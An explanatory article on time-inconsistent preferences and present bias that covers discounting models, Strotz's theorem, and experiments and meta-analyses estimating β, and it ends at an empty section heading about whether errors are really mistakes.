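# Time-inconsistent preferences, self-control and the divided self

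## What makes a person's preferences inconsistent over time?

Time-inconsistent preferences are preferences between the same dated options that change merely because time has passed. A person decides in January to start running in March, but when March comes would rather start in May, although their health, their diary and the weather are all as they expected. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study such changes of mind to help explain saving, dieting, addiction and procrastination. They also study them because someone who plans one thing and does another may not have one settled set of preferences. Philosophers have written about the problem since antiquity, under the names of self-control and weakness of will. The mathematical treatment is recent and starts from how a person weighs a future pleasure or pain against a present one.

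*Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) describes a person who tends to eat ice cream whenever it is at hand but doesn't buy it at the supermarket, where they are choosing food for next week and prefer something healthier. This is a preference reversal, in which a person prefers a larger, later reward when both rewards are far off but switches to the smaller, sooner one when it is near. Unpleasant tasks produce a similar reversal, as when an academic agrees to review a paper months before the deadline and then keeps putting the work off.

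Ericson and Laibson call preferences inconsistent when what a person wants on Saturday, in a given situation, differs from what they wanted on Monday for Saturday in that same situation. Someone who meant to exercise but stays at home with a twisted ankle has changed plans, but their preferences are consistent, because if asked beforehand, they would have said that they would stay at home if they twisted their ankle.

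### Three ways to discount the future

Utility is economists' measure of how much an outcome is worth to a person, and people usually give less weight to utility further in the future. In their review, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including the chance that it never arrives or that tastes will have changed. They use "time preference" only for the preference for utility now over utility later.

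The standard formula in economics is exponential discounting, which values a delayed reward by a constant proportion less for each unit of delay. A reward worth A units now has, at delay D, the value

V = A × δ^D

where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9 per day, 100 units are worth 90 a day ahead and 81 two days ahead. Paul Samuelson introduced this model in a five-page article in 1937 and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave that way. Economists adopted it anyway, and Frederick and colleagues put its success down to simplicity and a resemblance to the compound interest formula, since nobody had tested it.

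Psychologists who worked with animals in the 1960s and 1970s proposed a different curve, hyperbolic discounting:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The constant k sets how steeply value falls. At k = 1 per day, a reward loses half its value over the first day of delay, but only about one percent of its remaining value between day 100 and day 101.

Economists who wanted the same steep start in a more convenient form turned to the beta-delta model, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It is exponential discounting with one extra weight, β, on everything that is not immediate:

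V = A when D = 0, and V = β × A × δ^D when D is greater than 0

Present bias is the amount by which β falls below 1. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and it took hold as a model of individuals after David Laibson's 1994 dissertation. O'Donoghue and Rabin, two of the model's main developers, write in their 2015 survey *Present Bias* that economists chose it over the hyperbola largely because it is easier to work with. They now think it is also more accurate psychologically, because they believe nearly all of the departure from constant discounting is in how people weigh now against later. They concede that little direct evidence compares the two models.

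### Sixty units on Saturday or a hundred on Sunday

Suppose a person can have 60 units of enjoyment or relief on Saturday or 100 on Sunday. It matters that these units are not dollars. O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that someone who can freely borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate and spend it whenever they like, so their choices between payments on different dates need not show how they discount the future.

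Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day can have 60 units on Saturday or 100 units on Sunday. On Monday, the 60 units are worth 60/(1 + 5) = 10 and the 100 units are worth 100/(1 + 6), or about 14.3, so the person intends to wait. On Saturday, the 60 units are worth 60 and the 100 units are worth 100/2 = 50, so the person takes the 60. If D is the number of days until the smaller reward, the two values are equal when 60/(1 + D) = 100/(2 + D), which gives D = 0.5, when both rewards are worth 40. If the 60 units are due at noon on Saturday, the preference reverses at midnight on Friday night.

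| When the person compares | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Exponential, δ = 0.5 | Beta-delta, β = 0.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five days ahead | 10 or 14.3: wait | 35.4 or 53.1: wait | 1.9 or 1.6: take 60 | 30 or 50: wait |
| One day ahead | 30 or 33.3: wait | 54 or 81: wait | 30 or 25: take 60 | 30 or 50: wait |
| On the day | 60 or 50: take 60 | 60 or 90: wait | 60 or 50: take 60 | 60 or 50: take 60 |

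An exponential discounter's choice between the two rewards never changes as they get closer. The value of the later reward divided by the value of the sooner one is (100 × δ^(D+1)) / (60 × δ^D) = 100δ/60, which doesn't depend on the delay D. If δ is above 0.6, the person always prefers to wait for the 100 units, and if it is below 0.6, they always prefer the 60.

The column for δ = 0.5 shows that impatience alone does not make preferences inconsistent. This person gives up 40 units to get a reward a day sooner, and on Saturday weighs the two rewards exactly as the hyperbolic discounter does. But they already planned on Monday to take the 60 units, and they still plan to on Friday, so their choice on Saturday follows their plan.

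In the beta-delta column, the preference reverses only on Saturday, because β discounts every reward that is not immediate and the 60 units become immediate that day. The reversal also requires a strong enough present bias. With β = 0.75 and δ = 1, the 100 units are worth 75 on Saturday, so the person waits.

### Strotz's theorem

Exponential discounting is the only kind that keeps a person's plans consistent over time. The economist Robert Strotz proved this in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), which opened the modern study of the subject. He imagined a person with a fixed stock to consume over some period, who makes the best plan they can today and is free to reconsider at every later moment. Nothing unexpected happens, and the weight on each future date depends on how far off that date is, through a discount function λ(D). Strotz asked whether the person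 would stick to the plan.

The best plan today spreads consumption so that one more unit, multiplied by the weight λ of its date, adds the same amount at every date. If it did not, moving a little consumption from one date to another would improve the plan. Some time later the person plans again. Every remaining date is now nearer, so every date has a new weight. The old plan remains the best one only if the new weights are all the same multiple of the old weights, because then any two remaining dates compare as they did before. For this to hold however much time has gone by, λ must shrink by the same proportion in every unit of time, which means

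λ(D) = δ^D

Strotz called constant discounting the harmony case. He gave the example of a person who in 1956 divides consumption between 1957 and 1958. Under constant discounting, the relative weight of those two years is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so in 1957 the person confirms the division. If the discount depends on distance in time in any other way, the relative weight of the two years changes as they approach.

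A person with consistent preferences is not necessarily prudent. In a footnote, Strotz accepted a colleague's point that a person who keeps breaking plans may still behave more conservatively than one who follows through on them but discounts the future heavily at a constant rate.

The theorem applies only to discounting based on how far away a date is. Strotz asked how much weight he gave to drinking champagne next September 26. If the weight depends on how many months away the date is, it will probably rise as the date approaches. If the date matters because it is his birthday, the weight stays the same and no inconsistency follows, however unusual his ranking of the days of the year.

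### Seven hours now or eight hours later

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a preference reversal involving an unpleasant task. A person must do either seven hours of the task on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that on February 1 virtually everyone would prefer the seven hours, but that when April 1 comes, most people are apt to put the work off. They base this claim on introspection and everyday observation.

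The beta-delta model reproduces this reversal. Suppose each hour counts as one unit of unpleasantness, β = 0.75, and δ = 1, so the person has no long-run impatience. On February 1 both dates are in the future, so the seven hours count as 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, the eight hours count as 0.75 × 8 = 6, and the person picks April 1. On April 1 the seven hours are immediate and count as the full 7, while the eight hours still count as 6, so the person postpones. Any β below 7/8 gives the same result. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* reports a β estimate of 0.83 from participants who chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do.

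Ordinary impatience doesn't plausibly explain the postponement. An exponential discounter who puts the task off on April 1 must discount by more than an eighth per fortnight, and so would have chosen the eight hours back in February too. Compounded over 26 fortnights, that rate gives events a year away about three percent of the weight of events today. O'Donoghue and Rabin make the same argument in their 2015 survey, starting from a far smaller bias. An exponential discounter who cares just one percent more about today than about tomorrow has a yearly factor of 0.99^365 = 0.026. That person would care about 40 times more about now than about a year from now, which nobody does. A preference of a tenth of a percent per day gives a plausible-looking factor of 0.694 for the coming year, but the same factor would have to apply between the seventh year from now and the eighth. On this reasoning,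 any noticeable impatience over a few days is evidence against exponential discounting, even if no one has observed the person reversing a choice.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Observing a preference reversal requires asking a person to choose at two different times, but many experiments ask only once. On Monday, a hyperbolic discounter chooses 60 units today over 100 tomorrow, but also chooses 100 units on Sunday over 60 on Saturday. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) points out that these choices do not contradict each other, since they concern different days. Predicting that the person will change their mind on Saturday requires the further assumption that they will then choose between "today" and "tomorrow" as they did on Monday. Halevy distinguishes three properties that researchers had tended to conflate. Each requires the ranking of two dated rewards to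 stay the same under a particular shift in timing.

| Property | Day of asking | Days of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | stays the same | both move by the same amount |
| Time invariance | moves | move along with it |
| Time consistency | moves | stay the same |

Any two of time invariance, stationarity and time consistency imply the third. Suppose that on Monday a person ranks 60 units on Saturday against 100 on Sunday. By time invariance, on Saturday they will rank 60 units in five days against 100 in six days the same way. By stationarity, that ranking stays the same if both rewards move five days closer, to that Saturday and Sunday. So on Saturday the person ranks the original pair as they did on Monday, which is time consistency. The other two proofs use the same steps in a different order.

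The hyperbolic discounter with a fixed k satisfies time invariance but violates stationarity, and so must be inconsistent. The drinker in Strotz's birthday champagne example also violates stationarity. On Monday he may prefer one glass on his birthday to two glasses the day after, but prefer the two later glasses when both days are ordinary. He is still consistent, because he never disagrees with his earlier self about any particular day. A person can also satisfy stationarity and still break plans. Someone whose daily δ is 0.9 on Monday and 0.5 on Saturday, perhaps because money has run short, discounts exponentially on both days, but plans on Monday to wait and on Saturday takes the 60 units. These cases bear on which property reason requires. The philosophical blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

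Dasgupta and Maskin observe in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that the same confusion has given "hyperbolic discounting" two meanings. Some researchers use the phrase to compare a choice between near rewards with a choice between distant ones. Others use it to describe how a single choice changes as its date approaches. The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a person does not know how likely promised rewards are to vanish before they arrive. It makes sense to be more patient about a distant pair than a near pair, because if both distant rewards are still there when the time comes, the risk was probably low. But as the days pass and nothing vanishes, the person learns that the risk is low and becomes more patient, so they have less reason to take the sooner reward.

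Halevy tested stationarity, time invariance and time consistency on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student chose between 100 dollars immediately and sums from 99 to 110 dollars a week later, and made the same choice with both payments delayed by four weeks. Four weeks later, when the earlier of the delayed payments had become immediate, the students chose again. Of 117 students, 56 were time-consistent, and 15 of those violated stationarity. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 satisfied stationarity, so their choices in the first session did not show that they would later change their minds. Only 12 students satisfied time invariance but violated stationarity, as a fixed hyperbolic curve implies, and only 3 of those favoured the present.

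This is strong evidence against inferring inconsistency from choices made in a single sitting, but weaker evidence about present bias, since the rewards were money. Halevy notes that only 4 of the 25 students who took every immediate payment in one of the lists were time-invariant, as one would expect of people who are sometimes short of cash.

### Naive and sophisticated choosers

How people with time-inconsistent preferences behave depends on whether they foresee their reversals. A naive person believes their future preferences will match their present ones, while a sophisticated person foresees the reversals exactly. A partially naive person is aware of the bias but tends to underestimate it.

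If the hyperbolic discounter is naive, they expect on Monday to collect 100 units on Sunday, but on Saturday they take the 60. If they are sophisticated, they know on Monday that they will end up with the 60, which is worth 10 to them now. Since a guaranteed 70 units on Sunday would also be worth 70/7 = 10, they would sacrifice up to 30 of the 100 units to have Saturday's choice taken away. Restricting or penalizing one's own future options in advance is called precommitment. A naive person would sacrifice nothing for it, because they don't expect to take the 60.

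Strotz thought a person with insight who could not precommit would turn to what he called consistent planning, which means discarding every plan they know they will not follow and choosing the best of the rest. Suppose the unpleasant task takes seven hours on April 1, eight on April 15, nine on April 29 and ten on May 13, the final deadline, with β = 0.75 as before. On April 1 a naive person compares 7 with 0.75 × 8 = 6 and puts the task off, sure they will do it on April 15. On April 15 they compare 8 with 6.75 and put it off again. On April 29 they compare 9 with 7.5 and put it off once more, so they work for ten hours on May 13. A sophisticated person reasons backwards from the deadline. On April 29 they would postpone, because 9 is more than 7.5. On April 15 they would therefore be choosing between eight hours then and ten hours in May, and would postpone, because 8 is more than 7.5.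 So on April 1 the alternative to seven hours now is ten hours in May, which weighs 7.5, and they do the task at once.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show in their 1999 paper that a sophisticated person, who foresees their own self-control problems, always acts at least as early as a naive one with the same preferences. Acting earlier helps with a chore, but it can hurt with a treat that would improve with waiting, because someone who expects to give in next week has less reason to hold out today.

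Most people seem to be partly naive and partly sophisticated about their present bias. Some join savings clubs that lock their money away until Christmas, which a wholly naive person would see no reason to do. Others keep announcing that they will quit smoking tomorrow, though a wholly sophisticated person would expect to put it off again. In the transcription experiment, the estimates for individuals implied that participants understood only 9 to 18 percent of their own present bias.

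### Why reversals suggested a conflict within the person

A sophisticated chooser would pay on Monday to prevent themselves from doing what they will want to do on Saturday. Since this resembles one person paying to restrain another, it is natural to think of the chooser as two people. Strotz wrote of an "intertemporal tussle" and concluded that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared such a person to brothers who share an estate. Each year the eldest divides the proceeds and then dies, and the next brother takes over with favourites of his own. Later economists developed this comparison by modelling each moment's self as a separate agent in a game with its successors.

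An older view places the conflict within a single moment. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the soul is a charioteer with two horses, one noble and one unruly. *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), a background paper by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for that year's Nobel prize in economics, distinguishes the two views. In Strotz's model, the conflict is between selves at different times, such as a 30-year-old who plans to start saving at 35 and the 35-year-old who declines to. In the planner-doer model of Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin, a far-sighted part and a short-sighted part exist at the same time.

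The discounting formulas do not show which picture is right, or whether either is. At any given moment the hyperbolic discounter has one complete ranking of the options and acts on it. The question of multiple selves arises when someone asks which of the rankings held over time represents the person. Strotz thought this question had no good general answer, because weighing a person's earlier wishes against their later ones is as hard as weighing one person's welfare against another's. O'Donoghue and Rabin would judge a life by the preferences the person holds well in advance, with β set to 1. They report that looking instead for outcomes that are better from the person's perspective at every point in time often leads to the same conclusions.

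## How strong is present bias, and how is it measured?

In the beta-delta model, the size of β determines how often a person's choices depart from their plans. These reversals would be rare at a β of 0.99 and common at 0.5. Economists estimate β in experiments by offering people payments or chores on different dates. They also fit the model to data on saving, borrowing and phone use. The main estimates run from 0.5 to slightly above 1, and much of the spread comes from what the researchers offered and how soon people received it.

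### Choice lists

A standard method in economics is the choice list. The researcher fixes a sooner payment, say 100 dollars today, and asks the person to choose between it and a series of larger payments in a month, such as 101 dollars, 102 dollars and so on. Almost everyone takes the 100 dollars at the top of the list, and most people switch to waiting somewhere further down. The switching point shows roughly how much extra money makes the wait worthwhile. Cheung's overview of these methods, *Time Preference* (2024), explains that economists usually pay out one of the choices at random, so that people have a reason to answer truthfully.

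One list cannot separate present bias from ordinary impatience, so the researcher adds a second with both payments further away, for example 100 dollars in one month or a larger sum in two. Suppose someone switches at 112 dollars in the first list and at 105 in the second. In the second list, β applies to both payments and cancels out, so δ = 100/105, or about 0.95 a month. In the first list, β × δ = 100/112, or about 0.89. Dividing this by δ gives β = 105/112, or about 0.94.

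People may prefer 100 dollars today for reasons other than present bias. Cash in hand carries no risk that the researcher will forget to pay. A person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow may not want a second apple. Someone who finds the comparison difficult may make errors that look like present bias. If the researcher presents both lists in one sitting, the result also depends on the assumption of time invariance that Halevy questioned. Cheung describes asking participants again on the day the earlier payment is due as the more direct test, but it costs more and some participants drop out before the second session.

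### Convex time budgets

James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced the convex time budget in 2012 to estimate β, δ and the declining value of extra money from a single set of questions. The person splits an amount between two dates, and whatever they leave for the later date earns interest. At 25 percent interest, for example, they could take 16 dollars now, 20 dollars later, or a mixture such as 8 now and 10 later.

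The researcher repeats the question with different interest rates and dates. The person's response to higher interest shows how quickly extra money loses value for them. The researcher estimates δ from how the split changes when the wait is longer, and β from how it changes when the earlier date becomes today.

Andreoni and Sprenger tried to make the two payment dates equally trustworthy and convenient, according to *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019). They gave each participant a researcher's business card in case a payment failed to arrive, and split the participation fee so that everyone had something to collect on both dates. With these precautions, they found no present bias among their student participants.

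### Why work is a better measure than money

The borrowing and saving that O'Donoghue and Rabin warned about can hide present bias completely. Suppose someone wants a 100-dollar dinner tonight, and a researcher offers them 100 dollars today or 110 dollars in a month. If their credit card charges 2 percent a month, they can choose the 110 dollars, put the dinner on the card, and have 8 dollars left after paying it off. Waiting is the better choice however strong their present bias, so their answer shows only that they can borrow at less than 10 percent a month. Offering rest instead of money avoids this problem, because people can't borrow an hour of rest the way they borrow money.

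Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, measured present bias by having people divide up tedious work. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week experiment and based their main analysis on 80 of them. The participants transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows in Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. In week 1, they divided tasks between week 2 and week 3. Doing a task in week 2 could save them anything from half a task to one and a half tasks in week 3, depending on the question. In week 2, with the first batch due that day, they divided the tasks again. A computer then picked one of their decisions at random, and they had to do the work as they had divided it in that decision. Everyone who finished received 100 dollars in week 7, so the timing of the work did not affect the timing of the pay.

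In week 1, participants assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2. In week 2 they cut this to 24.1, about 9 percent fewer, which gives a β of 0.89. They also split cash between dates, with same-day payments handed over in the laboratory, and their β for money was 0.97. The contrast between work and money remained in the published version, *Working over Time* (2015). Participants with more present bias over work were also more likely to accept an offer to make their early plans more binding, which suggests that the cuts were more than routine changes of schedule.

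Participants differed widely. An estimated 56 percent were present-biased about work, while 29 percent had the opposite bias and took on more work when the day came than they had chosen in advance. A person's bias over money did not predict their bias over work; the correlation between the two was −0.05.

Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, found a larger gap in a three-day online experiment. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various rates of pay, either that day or on a later day, and all the pay arrived on day 3. They chose 14 percent fewer tasks when the work was for the same day. Estimates of β were 0.70 to 0.79 for work and 0.95 to 1.09 for money, the latter statistically indistinguishable from 1.

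Cerrone and colleagues also asked participants to predict their own choices. Participants expected to schedule 3.1 more tasks for a future day than for the present day, but the actual difference was 4.2. They were much more aware of their bias than participants in the earlier transcription experiment, who understood at most 18 percent of theirs.

When an experiment asks people to choose their workload in advance and again on the day, those who cut back may be responding to something they have since learned, such as that they are tired, rather than to present bias. Some experiments also carry out only one decision, picked at random. If today's decision has only a small chance of taking effect, choosing less work today brings only a small chance of relief. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks, first two days ahead and then just before starting, and found far greater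 present bias when the decision was certain to take effect. Experiments that carry out a randomly chosen decision may therefore understate the bias.

### Immediate payment in Nairobi

Some studies may have failed to find present bias over money because their "immediate" payments were not immediate enough. Andreoni and Sprenger's was a cheque that reached the student's campus mailbox by the end of the business day. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, tested whether those few hours matter. They ran convex time budgets with 494 people at a laboratory in Nairobi and paid them through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money system. In one version, same-day payments reached people's phones as they left the session, and people could withdraw the cash at a shop across the street. In the other, the payments arrived near the close of business.

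When the money arrived immediately, β was between 0.902 and 0.924. When it arrived at the end of the day, people gave it less than 1 percent more weight than later payments. Poverty alone is unlikely to explain the result, because people who were short of cash showed no more present bias than others.

The Nairobi results also weaken the objection that people borrow against experimental payments or save them. Someone who did so would put the whole budget on whichever date paid best. Most participants with substantial savings sometimes split the money even when waiting four weeks would have more than doubled it. Students in rich countries behave more like investors. At Berkeley, 86 percent of the choices about money put everything on one date. Balakrishnan and colleagues call comparisons between such different groups speculative, but a similar contrast appears in a study of Chinese pupils by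 Cheung, Tymula and Wang. The pupils took 7 percent more money and 4.2 percent more food on the sooner date when they decided on that date than when they decided in advance. Cheung and colleagues suggest that careful studies may have missed present bias over money because their better-off participants had few self-control problems.

### Averages across studies

Two teams have combined estimates of β from many studies. Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2021, covered 220 estimates from 28 articles, all from convex time budgets. The 2019 version gives an overall average of about 0.95 when it allows the true β to differ between studies. The average was 0.98 for money, statistically indistinguishable from 1, and 0.88 for work, though the figure for work came from only 24 estimates in nine studies.

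These averages may be too low if researchers who expected present bias left other results unpublished. Estimates from small, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the true value, so leaving out those with a β above 1 lowers the average. Imai and colleagues found modest signs of this, stronger for work than for money. Two methods of correction left β for work at 0.90 and 0.93, but another raised it to 0.99, which means almost no present bias.

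*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies and was not limited to those using convex time budgets. The version published in *Management Science* estimated β for money at 0.938 (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For other rewards, it estimated β at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no evidence of selective reporting. Present bias was stronger for work than for money, and stronger still for rewards that people consume.

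The two teams agree that present bias is weaker for money than for other rewards, but they disagree about whether it exists for money. Differences in method may explain part of this. In *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), an earlier version of their analysis, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found that convex time budgets were more likely than choice lists to give a β close to 1, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for other study features. They also found more present bias among adults in general than among university students. Only 13 of the 81 estimates in that version involved rewards other than money, so the figure for money rests on much more data than the one for other rewards.

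### Saving, payday loans and phones

Outside the laboratory, researchers infer present bias from behaviour that someone with time-consistent preferences would not show. Many American households carry credit-card debt while building up wealth in homes and pensions. An exponential discounter who is patient enough to build up that wealth should not keep paying card interest. A present-biased household can do both, because it wants to spend today and save from tomorrow on, and money locked away in a home or pension is hard to spend.

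Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, simulated households with uncertain incomes, credit cards, children and a choice between savings they could easily spend and savings they could not. They looked for the preferences that made the simulated households most like real ones in each of four age groups, comparing the share with card debt, the average debt, and the average wealth of households with and without debt. The best match was β = 0.50 and δ = 0.99.

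This is much stronger present bias than most experiments find, but the two kinds of estimate are not directly comparable. In a simulation of a whole life, "now" lasts far longer than the few hours that mattered in Nairobi. The estimate also depends on the model. If real households borrow for a reason that the simulation leaves out, the fitted β may reflect that reason rather than present bias.

Payday loans are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. A typical one costs 15 dollars per 100 borrowed for two weeks, or 391 percent a year, according to *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether borrowers wanted help to stop borrowing. The study covered 1,205 borrowers at 41 lending centres in Indiana, according to *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*,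 a summary by the research network J-PAL.

Allcott and colleagues measured how much borrowers valued a reward for avoiding future loans. Suppose the reward is 100 dollars and a borrower expects to earn it half the time. To a time-consistent person who doesn't mind risk, it is worth at most 50 dollars. A borrower who values it at 60 dollars is paying 10 dollars extra for the incentive to avoid future loans. Borrowers were willing to pay a significant premium for this incentive, so the researchers conclude that borrowers see themselves as time-inconsistent.

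Allcott and colleagues found that the least experienced quarter of payday borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, while the rest predicted correctly on average. The 103 experts the researchers surveyed had expected quite different results. In the model the researchers fitted to these results, banning payday loans makes borrowers worse off, while limiting repeat loans might help them.

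The evidence on phones comes from a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults, covering six major platforms (Brookings, *Digital addiction*, 2026). Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) found that temporarily paying people to use social media less reduced their use even after the payments ended, which is evidence of habit. Letting people set limits on their future screen time also cut their use substantially. People with consistent preferences would not need such limits, since they could just use their phones less. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, and that people are only partly aware of the problem.

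### What a β of 0.75 or 0.94 means

If δ = 1, someone with a β of 0.75 breaks a plan to wait when the sooner reward is worth more than 75 percent of the later one. With a β of 0.94, the sooner reward must be worth more than 94 percent of the later one. The table compares these two values of β for three choices, also with δ = 1.

| Choice | Plan in advance | On the day, β = 0.75 | On the day, β = 0.94 |
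|---|---|---|---|
| 80 units of enjoyment today or 100 tomorrow | Wait | 80 or 75: take the 80 | 80 or 94: wait |
| 7 hours of a chore today or 8 in two weeks | Do the 7 hours | 7 or 6: put it off | 7 or 7.5: do it today |
| Borrow and spend 100 dollars today, repay 115 in two weeks | Don't borrow | Gain 100, cost 86: borrow | Gain 100, cost 108: don't borrow |

The loan choice uses the typical payday fee and assumes that a dollar is equally useful on both dates. For someone whose car has just broken down, a dollar is more useful now than later, so they might borrow at this fee without any present bias.

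When the loan falls due, the borrower with β = 0.75 can repay 115 dollars, or pay the 15-dollar fee and owe 115 again in two weeks. If they expect to repay next time, extending the loan counts as 15 + 0.75 × 115, or about 101 dollars. That is less than 115, so they extend. They do the same every payday, and after five extensions they have paid 75 dollars in fees and still owe 115. With β = 0.94, extending counts as 123 dollars, so the borrower repays the first time. Only a naive borrower would keep expecting to repay next time. In Indiana, only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated their future borrowing.

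## Do hyperbolic choices show conflicting preferences or errors of calculation?

The estimates of β described so far mostly rest on the assumption that people's answers reflect what they want. But an exact answer to a question about delayed money requires working out how much value a sum loses over the wait, which few people can do in their heads. Someone who wanted to discount at a constant rate but miscalculated might give the same answers as a hyperbolic discounter, without any conflict between their present and future selves.

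Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the waiting from the choices and keeping the arithmetic.

### Fifty dollars shrunk twelve times

The researchers gave 500 online participants ordinary choice lists. Each list compared a payment of 40 to 52 dollars, up to seven years away, with smaller sums paid sooner. The payments were hypothetical because real ones would have required an experiment lasting up to seven years.

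The same people also completed an "atemporal mirror" of each list, with the same numbers and layout but no delay. In the mirror, 50 dollars in twelve months became 50 dollars "shrunk" twelve times, each time to 96 percent of its previous value. They could earn a real bonus from the mirrors, paid immediately.

A mirror has a right answer. Shrinking $50 by 4 percent once leaves $48, doing it 12 times leaves about $30.60, and doing it 84 times leaves about $1.60. Because there is no wait, a person's feelings about waiting don't affect the answer.

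Participants undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Enke and colleagues converted each answer into the yearly discount rate it implied. This rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay, and by 4.8 points, or 86 percent as much, for every twelve extra steps in the mirrors. Fitting the beta-delta model to the mirror choices gave δ = 0.96, the value the researchers had built in, and β = 0.85, which economists would normally read as clear present bias.

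People who undervalued a shrunken sum also tended to undervalue the matching delayed one. The correlation was 0.34, roughly what earlier researchers found when they asked the same people the same questions about delays on occasions several months apart.

### How a pull towards the middle bends the curve

Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, explain the pattern with a model of a person who is unsure what a delayed payment is worth to them. The person starts from a default answer, the one they would give before thinking, and moves only part of the way towards the true value:

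average answer = λ × true value + (1 − λ) × default

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for people who are less sure. Suppose someone has exponential preferences, so that a payment loses 4 percent of its value to them with each month of delay, and suppose their default is 50 dollars for a 100-dollar payment and λ = 0.8. Their true yearly discount rate is 39 percent at every delay, but their answers imply a different rate.

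| Delay of the 100 dollars | True value today | Average answer | Yearly rate the answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 96 | 87 | 82 percent |
| 1 year | 61 | 59 | 41 percent |
| 3 years | 23 | 28 | 34 percent |
| 7 years | 3 | 13 | 26 percent |

This person's preferences do not favour the present. The pull towards 50 makes the person look impatient over short waits, where true values are near 100, and patient over long waits, where true values are near zero.

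The errors also produce a pattern that no discount function can. This person values the 100 dollars at 59 dollars when asked about a whole year. When asked about two six-month waits in turn, they keep 73 percent of the value each time, which leaves 53 dollars. Any fixed set of weights on dates, hyperbolic or exponential, would give the same value both ways. Psychologists call this discrepancy subadditivity. Enke and colleagues found it to the same degree in delays and mirrors, and only among people who doubted their answers.

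A person like this need not break their plans. The pull depends on how long the wait is, not on when it starts, so on average they compare a Saturday reward with a Sunday reward the same way on Monday as on Saturday. A researcher who fitted a hyperbola to their answers would wrongly predict that their preferences would reverse.

Enke and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the questions to having to combine an amount with a delay, since people's doubts grew with the number of steps. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, attribute it to the trade-off itself, because two options are hard to compare when each is much better in some respect, as when one payment is far larger and the other far sooner. Their model also produces apparent hyperbolic discounting.

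### Doubt and harder sums

Cognitive uncertainty is a person's own doubt about whether their choice is the best one given their preferences. Enke and colleagues measured it after each list of choices. They told participants what their choices implied, for instance that they valued 50 dollars in a year at between 30 and 32 dollars today, and asked how certain they were of this, from 0 to 100 percent. They asked 645 people who chose between hypothetical payments and 500 who chose between food-delivery vouchers, some of which they really received. Each voucher was valid for a single week, up to a year away.

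In a study by Enke and colleagues, participants expressed some doubt about 75 percent of their decisions about money. When the same list of choices came up twice, they answered it differently 60 percent of the time. The yearly discount rate implied by their choices fell between a delay of about one month and a delay of seven years, by a factor of 4.5 in the doubtful decisions and by a factor of 2 in the confident ones. In decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency, the decline was a tenth as large as in the rest. The researchers conclude that errors cause at least 90 percent of the decline.

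That figure is less secure than the mirror results, which come from choices that give people nothing to feel torn about. Someone with conflicting preferences might also feel unsure and answer differently from one occasion to the next, so doubt could result from the conflict that the researchers want to rule out.

To make the problem harder, the researchers gave 302 other people the same kind of lists with either the amounts or the dates written as arithmetic problems, and 25 seconds to answer. Forty dollars, for example, became (4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)−12. Average uncertainty rose from 22 to 35 percent, and the answers became more hyperbolic. So difficulty can cause the pattern, but the experiment doesn't show how difficult an ordinary list is.

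### Which estimates of β survive

Researchers can estimate β from the whole discount curve by fitting the beta-delta model to choices over many delays. Enke and colleagues found that errors badly distort these estimates. The estimated β was 0.87 for decisions people were certain about and 0.72 for decisions they were unsure about.

Researchers can also use a front-end delay design, which compares the same wait starting now and starting later, as in the pair of choice lists described earlier. Because the wait is equally long in both questions, errors that depend on its length should largely cancel out. In the ordinary choices, people's implied yearly rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower when the wait began in four to six months than when it began today. The size of this effect was unrelated to how doubtful people were, and the algebra did not increase it. In the mirrors the effect went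 the other way, so the errors there can't explain it.

Enke and colleagues therefore recommend front-end delays for measuring present bias over money. By that measure, people have some present bias, but much less than the fitted curves imply.

### Are the mistakes really mistakes?

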